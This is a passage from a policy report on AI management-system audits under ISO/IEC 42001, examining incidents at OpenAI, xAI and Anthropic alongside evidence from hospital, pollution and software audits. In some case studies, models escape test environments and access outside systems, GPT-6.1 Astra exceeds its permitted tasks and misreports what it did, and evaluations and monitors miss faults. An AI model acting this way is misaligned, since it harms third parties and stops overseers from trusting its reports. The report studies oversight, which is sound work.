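OpenAI claims an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on its website but gives no date, so it is unclear whether the company held one in April 2025. If it did, the requirement closest to the failure was control A.6.2.5, which requires a developer to meet its own release criteria before deployment. OpenAI seems to have met them. An auditor who sampled this launch would have found good test results and a successful user trial, which would have satisfied the control on paper. A risk assessment under clause 8.2 might not have helped either, because it would probably have relied on the same tests. The testers' unease would have been an auditor's best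 clue, if someone had recorded it.

The update resembles Calder's February training, including the use of ratings, except that the harm lasted days instead of months. OpenAI undid the change, looked for the cause and altered its process for later updates, which looks a lot like the corrective action that clause 10.2 requires. A surveillance auditor could usefully have checked a year later whether the sycophancy tests had become part of the release process.

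OpenAI also concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch", which is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires a new risk assessment only for significant changes.

### Somebody rewrites Grok's instructions, May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa without being asked, often enough to cause an uproar among users.

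xAI, which develops Grok, already had a review process for prompt changes. Whoever made this edit got around it, according to the company's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces. The edit therefore went live without the check that xAI had designed for it.

Users noticed the same day, and CNBC Africa reports that many posted screenshots of the answers. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the answers stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on 15 May, the company said it had investigated and reversed the edit. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't edit them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

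xAI's published material mentions ISO/IEC 42001 as guidance but claims no certificate. For a certified company, the relevant requirement would have been clause 8.1, which covers the control of planned changes. An auditor could have recorded a nonconformity fairly easily, because somebody had broken the company's own rule.

Finding the breach would have been harder, because a change that skips review may have no approval record, and an auditor who sampled approvals would then miss it. The auditor would have to start from the live prompt's history and look for edits without a matching approval.

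A yearly audit could have helped more before the incident. Whether one employee can change the live prompt alone depends on permissions, which usually change much less often than models do. An auditor could test them by asking an engineer to try to change the prompt alone. Of the cases here, this one seems best suited to a yearly audit.

Auditors could also have followed up on xAI's promises. In July 2025, two months after the incident, the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) recalled the additional checks xAI had promised and asked which safety tests it completes before updating Grok, and whether any of them cover antisemitism. The letter linked the May update to answers in which Grok had denied the Holocaust, and asked whether xAI had followed a different process for that update. A surveillance auditor would normally ask such questions after an incident,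 but the answers would stay confidential.

Publishing the prompts lets outsiders see an edit once xAI has posted it. It doesn't show them changes to the model's weights or filters, and they have to trust that the published text is the one in use.

### Faults in the software that serves Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse, though the case involved no new model or new instructions.

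| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers meant for very long inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from 4 September, complete by 18 September |
| Answers contained stray Thai or Chinese characters, or obvious code errors | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| The software sometimes dropped the likeliest next token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

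Anthropic's postmortem gives both start dates for the token fault. Its status page, which Willison (2025) quotes, gives 26 August.

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine adjustment to how it spreads requests across its servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

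In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for Google's chips occasionally dropped the most probable token, and put a workaround in place. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The removal led to the token fault by exposing a different bug, in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens, that the workaround had been hiding. The bug appeared only under some conditions, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

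Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Its engineers also try the model themselves and release changes to a small group first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its test scores hardly suffered. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

Users noticed first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the increase to that day's adjustment. The first fix for the routing fault came 30 days after it began. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said that it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems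 that serve customers. It also switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

Anthropic held its certificate throughout. The first surveillance audit was due by 13 January 2026, so auditors could have arrived as late as 161 days after the routing fault began and 131 days after Anthropic started to fix it.

Clause 9.1, on monitoring, fits this case best. Anthropic was monitoring its models and could have shown an auditor the results, but the standard doesn't specify how sensitive the monitoring must be. The review of unintended changes under clause 8.1 couldn't start until somebody noticed one. It is hard to imagine a threshold for "significant" that would have included the 29 August adjustment, since large web services routinely make such adjustments. Until the complaints mounted, Anthropic would have met the requirements on paper.

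An outside test could easily have missed the routing fault too. In mid-August, an equality test with 250 answers would have included about two from the wrong servers, which is probably too few to detect the fault.

Anthropic doesn't report whether any of the faults changed how often Claude refused dangerous requests, so the faults may have affected quality more than safety. But checks that missed a month of wrong answers could also miss a modest drop in refusals.

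The routing fault reached other certified companies. On Amazon Bedrock, it affected up to 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Amazon's auditors finished their first surveillance audit in November 2025, about two months after Anthropic fixed the fault, and reported no findings. This was not necessarily a mistake, since the fault was small, had already been fixed, and arose at a supplier, and the auditors may not have sampled Bedrock.

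### Anthropic's test environments, January to July 2026

Harm can also come from a model that a developer is still testing. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' cybersecurity skills. The earliest incident dates from April. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

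Neither company knew about the connection. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped find the problem sooner.

Nobody noticed the first incident for at least twelve weeks. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had found the three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything.

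The search missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened* (2026), Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search left out a set of them. The incident came to light in August, at least six months after it happened, while Anthropic was gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September.

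Besides stopping the evaluations, Anthropic temporarily halted some training, tightened its security and made organisational changes, according to an automatically generated OECD entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Anthropic also brought in METR to investigate.

Anthropic was still certified. The incidents from April onwards fell between its first and second surveillance audits, and the January incident could have happened shortly before or after the first audit.

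The most relevant requirements concern suppliers. Clause 8.1 requires an organisation to control outside services that matter to its AI management system, and control A.10.3 requires a process for ensuring that suppliers' services fit its approach to responsible AI. An auditor could have asked for evidence that somebody had verified the isolation of Irregular's machines and, if there was none, recorded a finding without reading any transcripts. A yearly audit could therefore have caught this problem early, but only if the auditor thought to ask, and Anthropic points out that a test environment containing only fictional targets can look low-risk.

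An auditor sampling transcripts would have been very unlikely to find the three incidents that Anthropic found in July. They involved six runs out of 141,006, so an auditor who read a thousand runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic had the evidence in its own records, but nobody had searched them for this problem until July.

The standard's triggers also fit this kind of risk poorly. Clauses 8.2 and 8.4 require new assessments for significant changes, but a developer that puts a more capable model into an existing test environment may not consider the change significant, because only the model is different. Yet an open connection that is harmless with a weak model can be dangerous with a strong one.

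### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, in October 2026. The company designed it to handle complex tasks in ChatGPT and Codex with less human help. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release.

OpenAI's own safety tests had found the problems. The model sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission for without asking, and it didn't always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, she told the Journal that the model did worse than the previous version on two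 safety evaluations, which the Journal's report did not name. The model had improved in other ways, such as being less likely to slack off when a task got difficult.

ChatGPT users never received GPT-6.1 Astra, so they were not exposed to the problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, fifty days after the news.

If OpenAI was certified by then, control A.6.2.5 applied again, and this time OpenAI used its own criteria to catch the problem before deployment. The records of this decision would be valuable to an auditor, because a refused launch is much better evidence that a release gate works than another approved launch.

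The decision is also relevant to continual improvement. In April 2025, OpenAI used its tests for deception more to track progress than to block launches. After the GPT-4o update, it promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, and seventeen months later a model's inaccurate reports about its own actions helped to stop one. The standard is meant to produce this kind of improvement, but it may have played no part here. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident and might have held the model back under any process.

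A release gate also does not address harm during training and testing. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that the company had intended to work offline reached a public chatbot during a training run. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

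### Who noticed, and how fast

| Case | Who noticed first | Time until the developer recognised the problem | Certificate at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Some of OpenAI's testers before launch, then users and staff | 3 days | Unclear |
| Grok prompt | Users | Probably hours | None claimed |
| Claude serving faults | Users | About three weeks for the routing fault | Yes |
| Claude test incidents | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | 12 weeks or more; at least six months for the fourth | Yes |
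| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's testers | Before release | Claimed, undated |

The speed of detection depended mostly on how many people could see the problem. Anyone who opened ChatGPT in late April 2025 could have encountered the flattery, and Grok's answers were public posts. The routing fault took weeks to detect because it was intermittent and affected a small share of requests. The test incidents, arguably the most serious of the five cases, took months because they involved no users and the affected organisations didn't notice.

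Users are less likely to report changes that make misuse easier. People complain when an assistant flatters them or breaks their code, but someone who asks for help with a poison and gets it has no reason to report the answer. If a developer accidentally weakened a filter, user complaints would probably be the last place it showed up, and the developer would depend on its own tests.

Automatic monitors caught problems much faster than users did, taking 15 minutes in the September 2026 incident. But they find only what they were designed to detect. Anthropic's evaluations ran throughout August 2025 without detecting the routing fault, and OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 gave reassuring results for a model that was encouraging delusions.

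The public record does not show that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor noticed the problem in any of the five cases. This is not surprising for the three cases from 2025, because all three problems ended within about six weeks, usually too soon for a yearly audit to catch them.

These five cases are not a random sample, and they are too few to show how often audits or internal checks work. Most are public because a developer chose to explain what happened, often after users had complained. Some incidents come out only when somebody else reports them. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* mentions that OpenAI did not disclose its agents' hijacking of a German-language wiki until Reuters had made it public. Anthropic might not have searched in July for incidents of its own if OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

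Changes that a developer catches early leave even less trace. GPT-6.1 Astra made the news because OpenAI had planned an October launch and its head of safety systems talked to a newspaper. If an engineer runs a test, sees a bad score and drops the change, outsiders never hear of it. The public record also undercounts what auditors catch, because their findings are confidential. An auditor may have found a missing risk assessment at a frontier developer last spring and had it corrected without the public learning of it.

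### What the certification bodies did

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update mentions no certification body, special audit or suspended certificate. Neither do Anthropic's accounts of the serving faults and the July incidents. A certification body may still have acted without the public knowing, because short-notice audits are confidential.

Anthropic's test incidents are the most likely of these cases to have triggered the duty to notify the certification body, because the company halted evaluations and changed its organisation. OpenAI's promise to let behaviour problems block a launch could arguably also count, if the company held a certificate in May 2025. The serving faults probably didn't trigger the duty, because Anthropic responded mostly by improving its tests and tools.

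METR carried out the outside review that followed Anthropic's incidents, under an agreement separate from any certification. METR gets broad access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, far longer than a surveillance audit. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026, but it concerns the use of AI in Anthropic's own research and is separate from the investigation of the incidents, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

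Anthropic chose METR and agreed the terms with it, so this kind of review depends on the developer's willingness, but a certification body can call a short-notice audit itself. Unless Schellman has already called one, its auditors' next scheduled chance to ask about all four incidents is the surveillance audit due by January 2027, about a year after the first incident.

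## What studies of older certification schemes show about yearly audits

Audit findings are confidential, but researchers can still compare many certified organisations with uncertified ones. They have done so for quality, environmental and hospital schemes, but hardly at all for ISO/IEC 42001.

### Outcome studies of ISO/IEC 42001

No published study seems to compare harm or incidents at certified and uncertified AI developers. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on scoring the risks of AI systems, cites the nearest evidence, a study of logistics by Mazzinghy and colleagues and one of clinical settings by Ranjbar and colleagues. Both reported operational benefits after organisations implemented the standard, including gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust. A company can gain reputation and trust from a certificate even if its models are no safer.

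Certification bodies make stronger claims. Bureau Veritas promises "fewer operational incidents" in *ISO 42001:2023*, a page advertising its audits. Supporting that claim would require incident counts from before and after certification, or from similar companies without a certificate, and no such counts appear to be public.

The standard is less than three years old, so the gap in research isn't surprising, but it may persist. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and several already claim a certificate, which leaves few uncertified companies to compare them with. The many smaller companies that use AI would be easier to study, but the results might not apply to a company that retrains its own models.

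### Whether certified practice lasts between audits

Studies of hospitals give the closest view of what happens over a whole certification cycle. Hospital "accreditation" means an outside inspection of the hospital itself, which is closer to what ISO standards call certification. In *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures*, Devkaran and O'Farrell (2015) followed a 150-bed private hospital in Abu Dhabi from 2009 to 2012. Joint Commission International inspected it in December 2009. The researchers drew a random sample of patient records every month and scored the hospital on 27 measures, such as whether doctors assessed new patients within 24 hours.

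Joint Commission International inspects every three years and required nothing in between, so the hospital studied went longer without an outside check than ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows. Its average compliance was about 70% at the start of 2009, rose steeply before the inspection, dropped immediately afterwards, and then stayed at roughly 90% for three years.

At least part of the measured drop in compliance with the "time-out", a final check by the surgical team before an operation, is probably an artefact of the method. Compliance rose by about 7.5 percentage points a month before the inspection, fell by about 15 points right after it, and then stayed almost level. But the straight line the researchers fitted starts near 26% and passes 100% in the tenth month, which is impossible for a compliance rate.

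The plateau is encouraging for yearly audits, since staff kept up new habits for three years without outside checks. But it comes from one hospital, and only seven of the 27 measures concerned outcomes such as infections and deaths. The hospital's leadership, structure and services also stayed the same, so staff did much the same tasks in 2012 as in 2009, and the same habits still counted as good compliance. A developer's staff could follow their release procedure just as faithfully for three years while its tests missed new problems, as OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy.

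Other hospital studies have had mixed results on whether accreditation helps patients. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen found benefits, five found no benefit, and none found overall harm. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* reports 12 comparisons between accredited hospitals and a control group, on measures such as length of stay and deaths from heart attacks. Only one showed a statistically significant jump at accreditation, a rise in deaths among diabetes patients. The rise was smaller and not statistically significant in the health ministry's own hospitals.

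Differences in study design probably explain much of this disagreement. Several of the favourable studies in the review compare hospitals that comply well with hospitals that comply badly, mostly within one American and one Danish scheme. Hospitals that comply well may just be better run. The Mexican study instead tests whether a hospital improves, relative to others, once it becomes accredited, which is closer to the effect a certificate is supposed to have. Strong designs are also scarce. *Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety*, another review, found 14 eligible studies, only four of which tracked hospitals repeatedly before and after accreditation, as Devkaran and O'Farrell did.

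Aravind and Christmann (2011) found no significant overall difference in environmental performance between facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, and uncertified facilities. Certified facilities that implemented the standard well did perform better than uncertified ones, but those that implemented it badly did not. Ferron Vilchez (2016) explains that the poor implementers were firms that hadn't invested much time or money in maintaining and updating their management systems.

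That maintenance happens between audits, and it matters more for a developer than for most factories, because a factory may run the same process for years. Calder could keep its certificate without revising the threshold that exempted further training. Aravind and Christmann's result doesn't prove that upkeep improves performance, since good managers may both update their systems and pollute less, but it suggests a simple check. If the wording of a developer's release procedure hasn't changed since certification, after a year of launches and at least one surprise, an auditor has a good reason to ask who maintains it.

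Most of the evidence on ISO 9001, the quality standard, concerns financial performance. The largest recent study, *The economic value of accredited management systems certification* (Li, Moffat and Kneller, 2026), linked British certificates to company accounts, covering 34,583 firms with ISO 9001 and 14,060 with ISO 14001. Certified firms had higher revenue and productivity, but they also tended to be larger and older than the average business. Compared with similar uncertified firms, new adopters showed small short-run gains, estimated too imprecisely to distinguish from zero.

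Firms certified before Brexit and the Covid-19 pandemic kept up their revenue better than uncertified firms during those years, and most of this advantage came from small and medium-sized firms. UKAS, which published the study, accredits certification bodies and so has an interest in favourable findings, which makes the weak short-run result easier to trust than the favourable long-run one. Firms that renew a certificate for years may also be more resilient in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for.

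An older study, Corbett and colleagues (2005), found much larger gains, according to Li and colleagues' summary. Three years after adopting ISO 9000, the forerunner of ISO 9001, listed American manufacturers had much higher productivity and returns on assets than matched firms without it. Differences between the samples probably explain most of the gap. Corbett and colleagues followed large companies over several years, whereas the new adopters in the British data are mostly smaller firms that came late to a mature standard. Many of these smaller firms also changed their practices a year or two before receiving the certificate, which makes before-and-after comparisons less reliable.

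Frontier developers look more like Corbett's firms, since they are large and adopted ISO/IEC 42001 early. That gives some reason to expect commercial benefits but not much reason to expect safer models, because neither study measured defects or harm to customers, and revenue can rise while a product gets worse for its users.

Firms also differ in why they want a certificate. In a 2012 IAF survey that Li and colleagues cite, 47% of respondents said they wanted to improve their operations, 32% said customers required it and 13% wanted to satisfy regulators. The true share for improving operations is probably lower than 47%, because that is the most flattering answer. Firms that mainly want the certificate itself are more likely to make only the minimum changes, and a developer that sells to large companies has a commercial reason to want it.

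### What changes while inspectors are present

In the United States, the Joint Commission inspects hospitals without notice every 18 to 36 months, and each inspection lasts about a week. Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* describes how a team led by Michael Barnett used these inspections to study how observation affects care. The team studied patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. It compared patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after. The two groups had similar characteristics and reasons for admission.

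| Hospitals | Deaths within 30 days, other weeks | Deaths within 30 days, inspection weeks | Difference after adjusting for patients' characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.21% | 7.03% | 0.12 points lower |
| Major teaching hospitals | 6.41% | 5.93% | 0.38 points lower |

The overall difference is about one fewer death per 830 admissions. The margin of error runs from 0.01 to 0.22 percentage points, so it only just excludes no effect. To check the result, the researchers assigned random inspection dates to the hospitals 1,000 times. The real fall in deaths was larger than 99.5% of the falls they found with random dates.

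Nobody knows what the staff did differently, and the researchers say further work is needed to find out. Infection rates and other safety measures didn't change significantly. Jena, one of the team, suggests that fewer interruptions and more focus could help. Whatever the staff changed didn't last, because death rates went back up once the inspectors had left.

The direct safety benefit of an auditor's presence is probably smaller at a developer than at a hospital. Hospital staff treat patients while inspectors watch, so extra care that week reaches patients directly. A model already in service gives the same answers whether or not an auditor is present. Staff might take more care over a launch that week, but with 14 launches a year spread evenly, a five-day audit has only about a one-in-five chance of coinciding with one.

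If people work better when watched, interviews and demonstrations during the audit visit show the developer at its best. Auditors should put more trust in records from ordinary working days, provided that staff wrote them at the time.

Devkaran and O'Farrell recommend surprise visits as a remedy. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (2017) reports a randomised trial that compared them with the usual announced inspections. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues invited all 30 of Denmark's public hospitals, and 23 took part. The two groups did not differ in how well they met the performance indicators, according to a 2017 summary of the same title on AHRQ PSNet, an American patient safety site.

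This is compatible with the American result. Barnett's team compared weeks with and without inspectors, and every visit was a surprise. In the Danish trial, inspectors visited both groups, and only the advance notice differed. Being watched may well matter while advance notice has little effect. With only 23 hospitals, the trial could also have missed a modest difference.

Advance notice would help a developer even less if auditors relied on a year of dated records, because honest staff can't improve last spring's risk assessment in two weeks. This evidence suggests that the main benefit of a short-notice audit would be that it happens sooner, and that the surprise would matter little.

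### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best experiment on auditors' honesty comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The auditor reports to the state regulator, but the plant chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for a random half of 473 plants over two years. For those plants:

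- The researchers assigned an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year, while plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Independent engineers measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

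In the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many false readings fell just below the limit, where they would look plausible. The ordinary fee was also well below the cost of taking the samples, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from picking better firms. The plants then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest cut it most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to fear from an accurate report.

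An ISO/IEC 42001 client also chooses and pays its certification body. Duflo and colleagues list ISO 14001 certification among the markets with this conflict of interest. Certification bodies must follow independence rules and are overseen by accreditation bodies, but safeguards in Gujarat did not stop the false readings there. Auditors had to renew their licence every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose the licence for a false report.

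There are also good reasons not to apply the 29% figure to AI audits. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other sectors. Certification bodies sell to large companies, and it isn't known whether they charge too little to do the work properly. Pressure to please the client could also be harder to detect in an AI audit than in Gujarat, where auditors wrote down false numbers. An AI developer's auditor could please the client without falsifying anything, for example by accepting Calder's rule that only "major new models" need a risk assessment, a lenient judgement that is easy to defend.

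Second measurements would be the most useful part of the experiment to copy, but they are harder to do on a product that changes monthly. Unlike a smokestack, a model version may be gone ten days later, so a second team would need stored copies to rerun the safety tests and compare the scores. The team could also independently judge the same change log entries. An accreditation body would be a natural choice for this, since it already checks certification bodies.

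The effect of adopting only one of the reforms is less clear. Duflo and colleagues tested them as a package and can't separate their effects, though they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They argue that the reforms depend on each other. For example, if plants can still pick their auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with second measurements.

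Honest audit reports reduced pollution in Gujarat partly because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, whereas a certification body can only withdraw a certificate. Better incentives for auditors might make ISO/IEC 42001 audits more accurate without changing developers' behaviour nearly as much.

### Whether formal approval reduces failures

Change management usually includes deciding who must approve a change. The best-known evidence on this comes from software companies. DORA, a research programme, runs a yearly survey of people who build and run software. Its 2019 survey, *Accelerate State of DevOps*, had almost 1,000 respondents. DORA divided teams into four groups according to how often they deploy changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly they recover from problems, and how many changes fail, meaning that they degrade the service and need a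 fix.

| Group | How often the team deploys changes | Changes that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | Several times a day | 0–15% |
| High | Between once a day and once a week | 0–15% |
| Medium | Between once a week and once a month | 0–15% |
| Low | Between once a month and once every six months | 46–60% |

Respondents whose organisations required an outside body, such as a change advisory board, or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to belong to the low group. Part of this difference is built in, because the groups depend partly on speed and a board that meets every fortnight slows changes down by design.

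DORA found no evidence that outside approval reduces failures. *Accelerate*, a book from the same research programme, reports no correlation between outside approval and the share of changes that fail, and concludes that such approval is worse than none. DORA also found support for one way extra approvals could increase failures. They slow teams down, so teams release bigger batches of changes less often, and bigger batches fail more.

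However, the survey's respondents reported on their own organisations at a single point in time, so it can't show what caused what. DORA notes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals. If companies with riskier software use more approval boards and still have average failure rates, the boards may be helping, but the survey can't distinguish that from boards having no effect. The experiments in Gujarat and Denmark avoid this problem by assigning organisations at random, but nobody seems to have done that for change approval.

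The measure of failure also fits AI poorly. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic would count as a failed change because OpenAI had to roll it back, but a change that made a filter let through more questions about poisons would count as a success until someone noticed.

This evidence counts somewhat against asking certification bodies to sign off on every model update, because that could push a developer towards fewer, larger updates, which are harder to test. It doesn't count against yearly audits as such, because an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor doesn't approve releases and the standard doesn't require an approval board.

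DORA recommends that a colleague review every change and that automated tests catch the bad ones early. Teams should also record who wrote each change and who approved it. A developer that did this for system prompts would have a much better chance of catching an edit like the one to Grok in May 2025, as long as the software blocked any edit without a recorded approval.

Automated tests probably deserve less trust for models than for ordinary software. A test can check whether a payment system charges the right amount, but with GPT-4o, the testers' unease was a better guide than the automated results. A small panel with the power to delay a launch might be worthwhile for models, even if the average software team would be better off without one. A rollback repairs most software faults, but it can't undo the effects of advice that a user has already followed.

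DORA's other finding on approvals applies more easily to ISO/IEC 42001. Teams in which people clearly understood the steps for getting a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the elite group. This is also a correlation, but it concerns something the standard leaves the developer to decide, which is what counts as a significant change. An auditor can check whether engineers understand the steps by spending an afternoon asking three of them separately what they would have to do before editing the system prompt. If their answers differ, the written procedure probably isn't controlling the changes made between audits.

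## Rules that start a review when a model changes

The hospitals and factories in those studies could expect inspectors every year or every few years, regardless of what had changed since the last visit. Other rules require a review when something changes, or shorten the interval between reviews. How useful these rules are to a developer that releases a model every month depends on what starts a review, how soon it must finish, who decides whether a change is large enough to need one, and what the reviewer examines.

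### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

In the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most medical devices that carry more than a low risk. If it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it must make a new submission before selling the changed device. The company itself decides whether a change requires a submission, as a developer does under ISO/IEC 42001, but under FDA guidance it should document a decision not to submit.

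This rule suits software that improves with new data badly, because each retraining could mean another submission. In December 2022 Congress therefore gave companies the option of a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI software two years later. Suppose a company sells software that flags bleeding in brain scans and expects to retrain it several times:

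1. The company lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining the software to read scans from another make of scanner.
2. It writes a protocol that sets out the data it will use, how it will retrain, which tests the new version must pass and how it will release the update and inform users. It fixes the pass marks now.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, singly and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
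4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the company has to follow the plan.
5. When the company retrains the software, it runs the agreed tests. It can release a version that passes without a new submission, and it keeps the records. It can't release a version that fails.

The plan can't change what the device is for, so software that flags bleeding can't start recommending surgery. The FDA also advises companies to list only a limited number of changes, each of which they can test. Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rule, and changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

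The main advantage is that the FDA settles in advance which changes are acceptable, so engineers don't have to decide under deadline whether an update is "significant". The company also can't lower a pass mark for a version it likes. The third step would have suited OpenAI's GPT-4o update, because each part of that update had looked beneficial on its own.

The FDA has authorised change plans for a range of devices. Outsiders can often see which changes a plan allows, but not how many updates later failed their tests, so it is hard to say how well the plans work.

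The mechanism would also be harder to apply to a chat assistant. Radiologists can check whether a scan shows a bleed, but nobody can write a comparable answer key for everything people ask a general-purpose model. In the experiments by Betley and colleagues, training on insecure code changed answers unrelated to code. A plan for a frontier model would therefore need a much wider set of tests than the purpose of the update suggests.

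### California's rule on modified models

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report gives basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, which many developers already publish with a new model, can serve as the report.

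The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in a published safety framework how it determines when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer sets its own threshold, as under ISO/IEC 42001, but outsiders can read it and compare it with those of other developers. The developer must also comply with its framework. Within 30 days of making a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification. The law doesn't define "material modification" either, as DLA Piper (2025) notes.

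Anthropic had argued that developers should update system cards when they substantially modify a model, so the trigger isn't controversial among developers. The argument is over what counts as a substantial modification, and the law doesn't define "substantially modified". From 1 January 2027, a state department will review definitions such as "frontier model" every year, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, but that review may never cover a term that has no definition.

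The law also covers only a narrow set of risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without human oversight or escaping control. A weaker filter on questions about chemical weapons could matter under this definition, although the law doesn't specify whether changing a filter setting counts as modifying the model. The definition would not have covered GPT-4o's flattery.

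Internal use doesn't trigger a report, because "deploy" means making a model available to a third party. For internal use, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Claude's unauthorised access to three organisations during tests would probably not count as one, since most parts of the definition require death, injury or a catastrophe.

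SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to examine a model before launch. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties afterwards, including for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The law has been in force for less than a year, and the state's most prominent case against a frontier developer so far relies on other grounds. In November 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the state sued OpenAI for developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the grounds are public nuisance and unfair competition, neither of which requires a developer to have failed to report on a modified model. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

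### The update triggers in the EU Code of Practice

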